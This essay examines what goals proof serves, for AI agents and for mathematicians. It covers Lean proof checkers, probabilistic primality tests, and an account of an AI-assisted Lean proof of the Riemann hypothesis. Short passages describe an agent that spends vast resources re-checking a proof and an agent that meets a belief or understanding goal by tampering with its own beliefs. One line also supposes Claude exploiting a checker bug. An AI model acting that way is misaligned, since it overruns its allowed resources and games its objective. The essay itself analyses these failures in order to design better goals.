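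The guarantee assumes that the set theory used for the models is consistent, and this has to be trusted on outside grounds. Löb's theorem explains why some assumption of this sort is needed. Con-leche checks proofs in Lean's logic, and the proof about con-leche is itself a Lean proof. If that proof showed without any assumption that con-leche never accepts False, Lean would in effect have proved its own consistency, which would be a sign that Lean was inconsistent.

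There is a second loop, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof that con-leche has no bugs. The proof would have had to trigger that bug by accident, or Claude would have had to exploit it, which Breitner says he has never seen unprompted. Anyone who still worries can check the same proof with other programs.

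The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may also have bugs, and so may the software the program runs on. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also be in Rust's. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four extra checkers: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. A single command runs all of them.

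### When should an agent stop checking?

A careful agent keeps a little doubt about whether it holds a proof, however many checkers accept its string. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that this doubt could keep a machine busy forever. Even if its goal is just to make a million paperclips, it will never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting. Similarly, the machine in Minsky's story could finish its proof in an afternoon and then use the solar system's resources to keep checking it.

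Suppose an agent has a string that a checker has accepted, and its credence that the string is faulty is 0.01. Each further check has an even chance of exposing a faulty string, independently of the others, and never rejects a correct one. If the agent discovers a fault, it can go back to searching, with an even chance of finding a correct proof. Holding a correct proof is worth 1. The next check is then worth

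0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

the probability that the string is faulty, that the check exposes it, and that the agent then puts things right. If the string passes, its doubt falls to about 0.005 and another check is worth about half as much. The value keeps halving but never reaches zero. With a proof goal and nothing else to care about, the agent always has a slight reason to check again.

With the belief goal, an agent whose utility is simply its credence in p expects to gain nothing from honest checking, because its expected credence afterward is the same as its credence now. It does expect to gain if it instead values each extra "nine" of certainty equally. Let its score be −log₁₀(1 − cr(p)), which is 2 when cr(p) is 0.99 and 3 when it is 0.999. For simplicity, suppose that p is false if the string is faulty, so a failed check brings both the credence and the score to zero.

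| Further checks passed | Doubt left | Value of next check, proof goal | Value of next check, counting nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.287 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.00008 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0000025 | 0.301 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000025 | 0.301 |

A small penalty for effort stops the agent with the proof goal. If the penalty is 0.000001 per check, the agent runs at most twelve more checks and then quits. Making the penalty a million times smaller adds only 20 checks to that limit. The same penalty doesn't stop the agent that counts nines, because each check is worth about 0.3 to it, however many it has already run. It will go on forever unless the penalty per check is larger than that. This agent is dangerous because its scoring rule has no upper limit, not because it has doubts.

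A threshold ends the checking in either case. If the belief goal requires a credence of 0.9999, the agent can stop after seven successful checks. A threshold of exactly 1 would also end honest checking, because no number of checks would get the agent there.

Designers could similarly let the agent with the proof goal stop once its credence that it holds a proof reaches 0.9999. They should use this threshold only as a stopping rule, because defining success by it would turn the proof goal into a belief goal, which the agent could meet more easily by altering its own beliefs than by finding a proof.

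Checks are probably less independent than assumed, because rerunning the same program repeats any bug in it. To keep reducing its doubt, the agent has to write new checkers, build different machines to run them on, and prove theorems about the checkers, much as the Lean community did in 2026. An agent that ignored the time and resources this takes, and had no level of doubt it would accept, would continue after people had lost interest.

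Eventually most of the agent's doubt would be about the axioms of F, which no checker for F can test. The agent could still search for a contradiction in F, and switch to a weaker system if it found one and its goal allowed the change. If F is consistent, that search never ends, and every extra computer lets the agent search a little further.

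## Which of these goals do mathematicians pursue?

Nobody gives mathematicians an exactly specified goal, so we have to infer what they want from what they do. They publish long proofs that may well contain mistakes, but they won't accept a random test as establishing a theorem, even when the test is less likely to be wrong. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), the philosopher Don Fallis considers the goals that might explain this difference and finds none that satisfies him.

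### A test that is almost never wrong

His main example is deciding whether a number n is prime. *Trial division* means dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to √n. If none divides n evenly, n is prime. This counts as a deductive proof, because anyone who carries it out correctly gets the right answer.

Michael Rabin published a much faster test in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. It looks for *witnesses*, which are numbers below n with a property that no number below a prime can have. If 91 were prime, dividing b⁴⁵ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 or 90 for every b from 1 to 90. But 2⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 57, so 2 is a witness and 91 must be composite. Rabin proved that if a number above 4 is composite, at least three-quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. Of the 90 numbers below 91, 72 are witnesses.

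The test picks k numbers below n at random and classifies n as prime if none of them is a witness. If any of them is a witness, n is certainly composite. A composite number passes the test with probability below 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 picks.

The confidence that a pass justifies also depends on how likely n was to be prime before the test, as Easwaran (2009) explains in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*. For a random 200-digit number, the odds against being prime are about 459 to 1. If 20 picks produce no witness, the chance that the number is composite is at most 459/4²⁰, or about one in 2.4 billion.

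Evidence that a number is very probably prime would satisfy nearly any belief goal and leave an agent with an accuracy goal almost nothing to improve. People rely on such numbers for encryption. But mathematicians keep a list of the largest known primes, and they add a number only when there is a deductive proof that it is prime. Fallis quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who wrote that very probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but apparently not for mathematics.

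In 1997 Fallis had used the example of a test-tube method for finding out whether a graph has a route along its edges that visits every vertex exactly once. A scientist makes DNA strands for the vertices and edges, designed to join up only where the graph allows it. After mixing huge numbers of copies, the scientist filters out every strand that has the wrong length or misses a vertex. Any strand that remains encodes a route. If none remains, there is almost certainly no route, and using more copies makes the remaining doubt as small as anyone likes.

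### The goals Fallis considered

In reply to the suggestion that mathematicians just care more than other scientists about avoiding error, Fallis argues that the Rabin test can be more reliable than trial division, because it needs far fewer calculations and so has fewer chances to go wrong. It also has more redundancy. Suppose n is the product of two large primes, and a computer gets one division in a billion wrong. Trial division fails if the computer gets the division by the smaller prime wrong, so its chance of error is one in a billion. In the Rabin test, most of the numbers picked would show that n is composite, and the computer would have to make a mistake on all of those. With 20 picks, the chance of error is still only about one in a trillion.

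In 2002, mathematicians found a fast deductive test that may be more reliable than Rabin's. But they had always accepted trial division as proof, so a concern for reliability can't explain why they accept some methods and reject others.

Mathematicians might instead want to be able to find their errors later. Someone who doubts a proof can recheck its steps, whereas the Rabin test leaves only a list of numbers that aren't witnesses. Fallis answers that rechecking a proof often fails to reveal the error. Kempe's mistake about map coloring went unnoticed for 11 years, and in another case two groups of topologists produced proofs of contradictory results and nobody could find an error in either proof. Someone who doubts a Rabin test can pick more numbers, and if n is composite, one of them will almost certainly be a witness.

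Another suggestion is that a proof makes its conclusion certain if nobody has made a mistake, while the Rabin test can fail without any mistake. Easwaran reports Fallis's reply that mathematicians also accept proofs with missing steps. Gödel, for example, only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem when he announced it. A reader who checks every line of a sketch and finds no mistake still doesn't have a guarantee.

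Fallis agrees that mathematicians like proofs that show why a theorem is true, but says they don't insist on such proofs. They accept trial division, for example, even though it doesn't show why a number is prime.

He admits that some goals would explain the refusal, but objects to each of them:

| Possible goal | Why it excludes the Rabin test | Fallis's objection |
|---|---|---|
| To have deductive proofs for their own sake | The test isn't one | This leaves unexplained why proofs are worth having |
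| Never to be wrong through bad luck | The random picks can all miss | It is no better to be wrong through a slip, which may be likelier |
| To use methods that can't fail if carried out correctly | The test can | People do make mistakes, so the guarantee brings no actual benefit |
| To use methods that work throughout mathematics | Good random tests exist for only a few kinds of question | Mathematicians could still use them for those |
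| To use methods with at least one of several virtues | The test might have none of them | It isn't clear what the virtues would be |

The first of these is close to a proof goal, and it fits mathematicians' behavior better than any goal about belief does. Fallis finds it unsatisfying because he expects proof to be a means to something else. A few mathematicians, such as Doron Zeilberger, think instead that the practice should change. Some truths have only proofs too long for any person or computer to produce, so a community that insists on proof will never establish them.

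### Three replies

Easwaran thinks Fallis overlooked *transferability*, a goal of the community rather than of its individual members. A proof is transferable if an expert who thinks through its steps will come to believe the conclusion without having to trust the author. Deductive proofs usually have this property, even when they skip steps that experts can fill in.

The printed calculations from a random primality test aren't enough to convince a reader, who also needs to know how the numbers were chosen. Suppose an author reports that 91 passed the Rabin test with 9, 10, 12 and 16. Every calculation would be correct, although 91 is 7 × 13, because these four are among the 18 numbers that fail to show that 91 is composite. Four numbers picked at random would all fail with a probability of only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But the calculations look the same whether the author picked the numbers at random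 or chose them to mislead.

Fixing the list in advance, for example by using the digits of π, doesn't fully solve this. An author who needed just one prime from a large set could search the set for a composite number that happened to pass. Readers could rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran accepts that this would convince them, but says they would be reproducing an experiment, as scientists do, and not receiving the author's proof.

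Jeffrey Jackson replied in the same journal issue that random arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition. Fallis answered in 2011 that collective goals do matter, but that the goal of transferability doesn't justify rejecting random tests completely. Easwaran had already partly conceded this. He thinks insisting on transferable proofs improves mathematical knowledge slightly, and that accepting reproducible tests might produce much more knowledge.

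Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* defends the mathematicians on other grounds. Suppose someone claims to know that n is prime just because it passed the Rabin test. Primes have no witnesses, so this person can deduce that the next number picked at random below n won't be a witness. Hamami compares this to an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three-quarters are black. If 20 random draws with replacement all come up white, we can be extremely confident that the next ball will be white. But most philosophers would deny that we know it, just as they deny that the owner of a lottery ticket can know before the draw that it will lose.

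The two cases differ somewhat, because a ticket's odds give no information about which ticket will win, whereas the result of a Rabin test depends heavily on whether n is prime. Hamami accepts that this makes the evidence better, but still not good enough for knowledge. One reason comes from the philosopher Martin Smith, who asks whether an error would need explaining. If the Rabin test failed because the random picks all missed, that would just be bad luck, but a wrong answer from trial division would need an explanation, such as a faulty chip. This gives some support to the goal of avoiding bad luck, which Fallis had found hard to motivate. But Hamami's argument is only about knowledge, and he allows that someone could reasonably believe n to be prime after the test. Mathematicians whose only goal is accuracy would have no reason to ask for more.

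The third reply comes from Lercher (2002), who suggests in *What Is the Goal of Proof?* that proofs serve the goals of natural science. Galileo wanted to test whether falling objects gain speed at a constant rate. He couldn't measure this directly, so he proved that if they did, the distance fallen would grow with the square of the time, and he measured distances instead. He could have checked the geometry behind that step by packing marbles into triangular frames, but the proof was far easier. Descartes spent three years on lens-grinding machines to test a result he could prove easily, then relied on proof alone for more complicated lenses.

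Fallis (2002), in *Response to "What Is the Goal of Proof?"*, agrees about these cases, because the proofs were both easier and more reliable than the experiments. But for a scientist who needs large primes for an encryption scheme, the Rabin test is easier and more reliable than a proof. Lercher's examples give scientists a reason to want some proofs, but mathematicians always insist on a proof.

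### Methods and understanding

Fallis dismisses understanding as a goal because mathematicians don't require it. But that shows only what they will accept, and people can want something very much and still accept some things that lack it.

Yehuda Rav argued in a 1999 essay, "Why Do We Prove Theorems?", that proofs matter mainly for the methods and concepts in them. He imagined an infallible computer that could instantly say whether any mathematical statement was true. Someone with an accuracy goal would want nothing else. Rav thought such a machine would be a disaster for mathematics, because people would stop looking for proofs and so stop developing new methods. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture have produced methods that would be valuable even if the conjecture were false.

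The geometer William Thurston held that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he wrote that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, completed by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken in 1976, was controversial because people wanted a proof they could understand. He thought doubts about the theorem had little to do with it. He also described his own work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved many theorems about them, and other mathematicians soon began leaving the field. He thought they left partly because he had given them results when they wanted ways of thinking.

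Terence Tao (2026) had a similar worry in September about the Navier–Stokes equations. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so learning whether solutions can blow up wouldn't transform weather forecasting. Tao valued the problem as a source of further advances in mathematics, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

Rav, Thurston and Tao care about learning new methods, which none of the three goals captures. A sentence can be true, and everybody can have its proof on their computer and believe it, without anyone learning a new method.

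### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Until 2026 this situation was mostly hypothetical. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The result also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of Riemann's function that help describe how primes are distributed. As Maier points out, there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code.

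Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his checks as they came in that day:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 modules compile | Missing or broken parts |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel rechecks every module | Code that interferes with Lean while compiling |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepts the exported proof | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
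| 21:19 | con-leche accepts it and matches the theorem statements | Another checker's bug, or a swapped statement |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean accepts every module | A bug that the other checkers share |

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed once he raised it. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

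The formal statement is that if Riemann's function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s = 1, where the function has no ordinary value but Lean has to assign it one. Sixteen months before the proof appeared, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that produced this statement, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof.

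On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. They had put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof from an exported file that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate round of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also finished that day without errors.

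The proof therefore met all three goals within about a day. The hypothesis had been true all along, anyone could download a correct proof, and experts were confident of the answer.

It also affects Fallis's example. Miller showed in 1976 that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number has a fairly small witness. Eric Bach later showed that one always lies below 2(ln n)², which is about 424,000 for a 200-digit number. Checking every number up to that limit now gives a deductive proof that n is prime, with no random picks. But this method takes about 20,000 times as many checks as the Rabin test and depends on a proof that nobody has read in full, so an agent with an accuracy goal would have little reason to switch to it.

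### How mathematicians reacted

Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) collects the first responses to the proof. Sutherland called the result "an historic moment". Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because, in his view, a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. But he thought that mathematicians wouldn't be satisfied with 17 million lines of code and that distilling the ideas would take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano were already discussing what its new ideas might make possible.

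The only proof of the Riemann hypothesis people had was Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In September, he had said that Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem tells us nothing about mathematics, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports, but people could already read Wiles's proof of that theorem.

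Alpöge and his collaborators announced two other results on the same day, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists all three from most to least "digested". The first is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up when no outside force acts on the fluid. It exists both as a readable paper and in Lean. The second is the corresponding result for the Navier–Stokes equations, whose written proof Torres describes as readable but incomplete. The Riemann hypothesis is last because its proof existed only in Lean. It would hardly have come last if Tao had ranked the results by fame or by how thoroughly people had checked them.

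People began working to understand the proof almost immediately. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 simpler-looking hypotheses without proving any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a "readable edition" of about 300,000. The 76,000-line version passed all six of Lean's kernels the next day. At one line per second, a person could read it in 21 hours, compared with more than six months for the original.

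Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes. They would already have known that the hypothesis was true, since the checks had settled that ten days earlier.

### A fourth goal, or a stricter proof goal?

One explanation for this demand is that mathematicians have a proof goal but don't count everything Lean verifies as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede take this view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have traditionally been arguments that mathematicians can grasp and share, and that a proof must be such an argument to justify mathematical beliefs. On this reading, the goal is to have a correct proof that experts can follow, and in November 2026 nobody had one for the Riemann hypothesis.

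Easwaran's notion of transferability only partly supports this reading. Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept the Lean proof, since its correctness doesn't depend on how they found it. But experts are convinced because programs accepted it, not because they thought through its steps, which is why Friedman called such belief an appeal to authority. In 2009 Easwaran regarded computer proofs as a borderline case, and this proof is one too.

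The stricter goal is hard to apply to proofs that people can follow but don't learn much from. Anyone can confirm that 97 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. This proof is short, readable and transferable, but it doesn't explain anything. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis short enough to read line by line might explain just as little.

It also can't explain why mathematicians keep proving theorems that already have good proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave, and others have since found well over a hundred more. An agent that wanted only one readable proof would have stopped after the first. Tao wants his colleagues to put less emphasis on being first and more on what he calls canonicalization, in which a theorem receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett quotes this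 from Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians.

Understanding can also grow without a finished proof. Rubinstein's guide leaves its main inequality unproved, so it does not advance a proof goal, strict or not. It can still help a reader see how the argument is supposed to work.

For these reasons it seems better to treat understanding as a fourth goal, and wanting a readable proof as a stricter form of wanting a proof. A readable proof often helps people understand, and mathematicians appear to want both readability and understanding. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts 2026), a guest essay published on Tao's blog in October, says that people who prove a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas. That is a duty to help others understand, and someone could write a correct proof and still neglect it.

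Readability doesn't make up for errors, though. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, several people found problems in it using AI models within about eight hours. If those problems are fatal, the draft may still contain useful ideas, but it doesn't meet even the ordinary proof goal.

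A fourth goal, understanding why p is true, needs as careful a definition as the others. If the goal were only to *feel* that one understands, an agent could meet it by tampering, just as it could with a belief goal. It is better to test understanding by what someone can do, such as explain the main ideas, say which steps would fail if an assumption changed, and adapt the method to a different theorem.

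An AI might pass a test like that before any person does. Sernau's team and Claude made the proof more than 200 times shorter in five days, which suggests some practical grasp of how it works. But this goal, unlike the other three, is partly about people, because mathematicians want to understand the proof themselves and wouldn't be content if only Claude could explain it.
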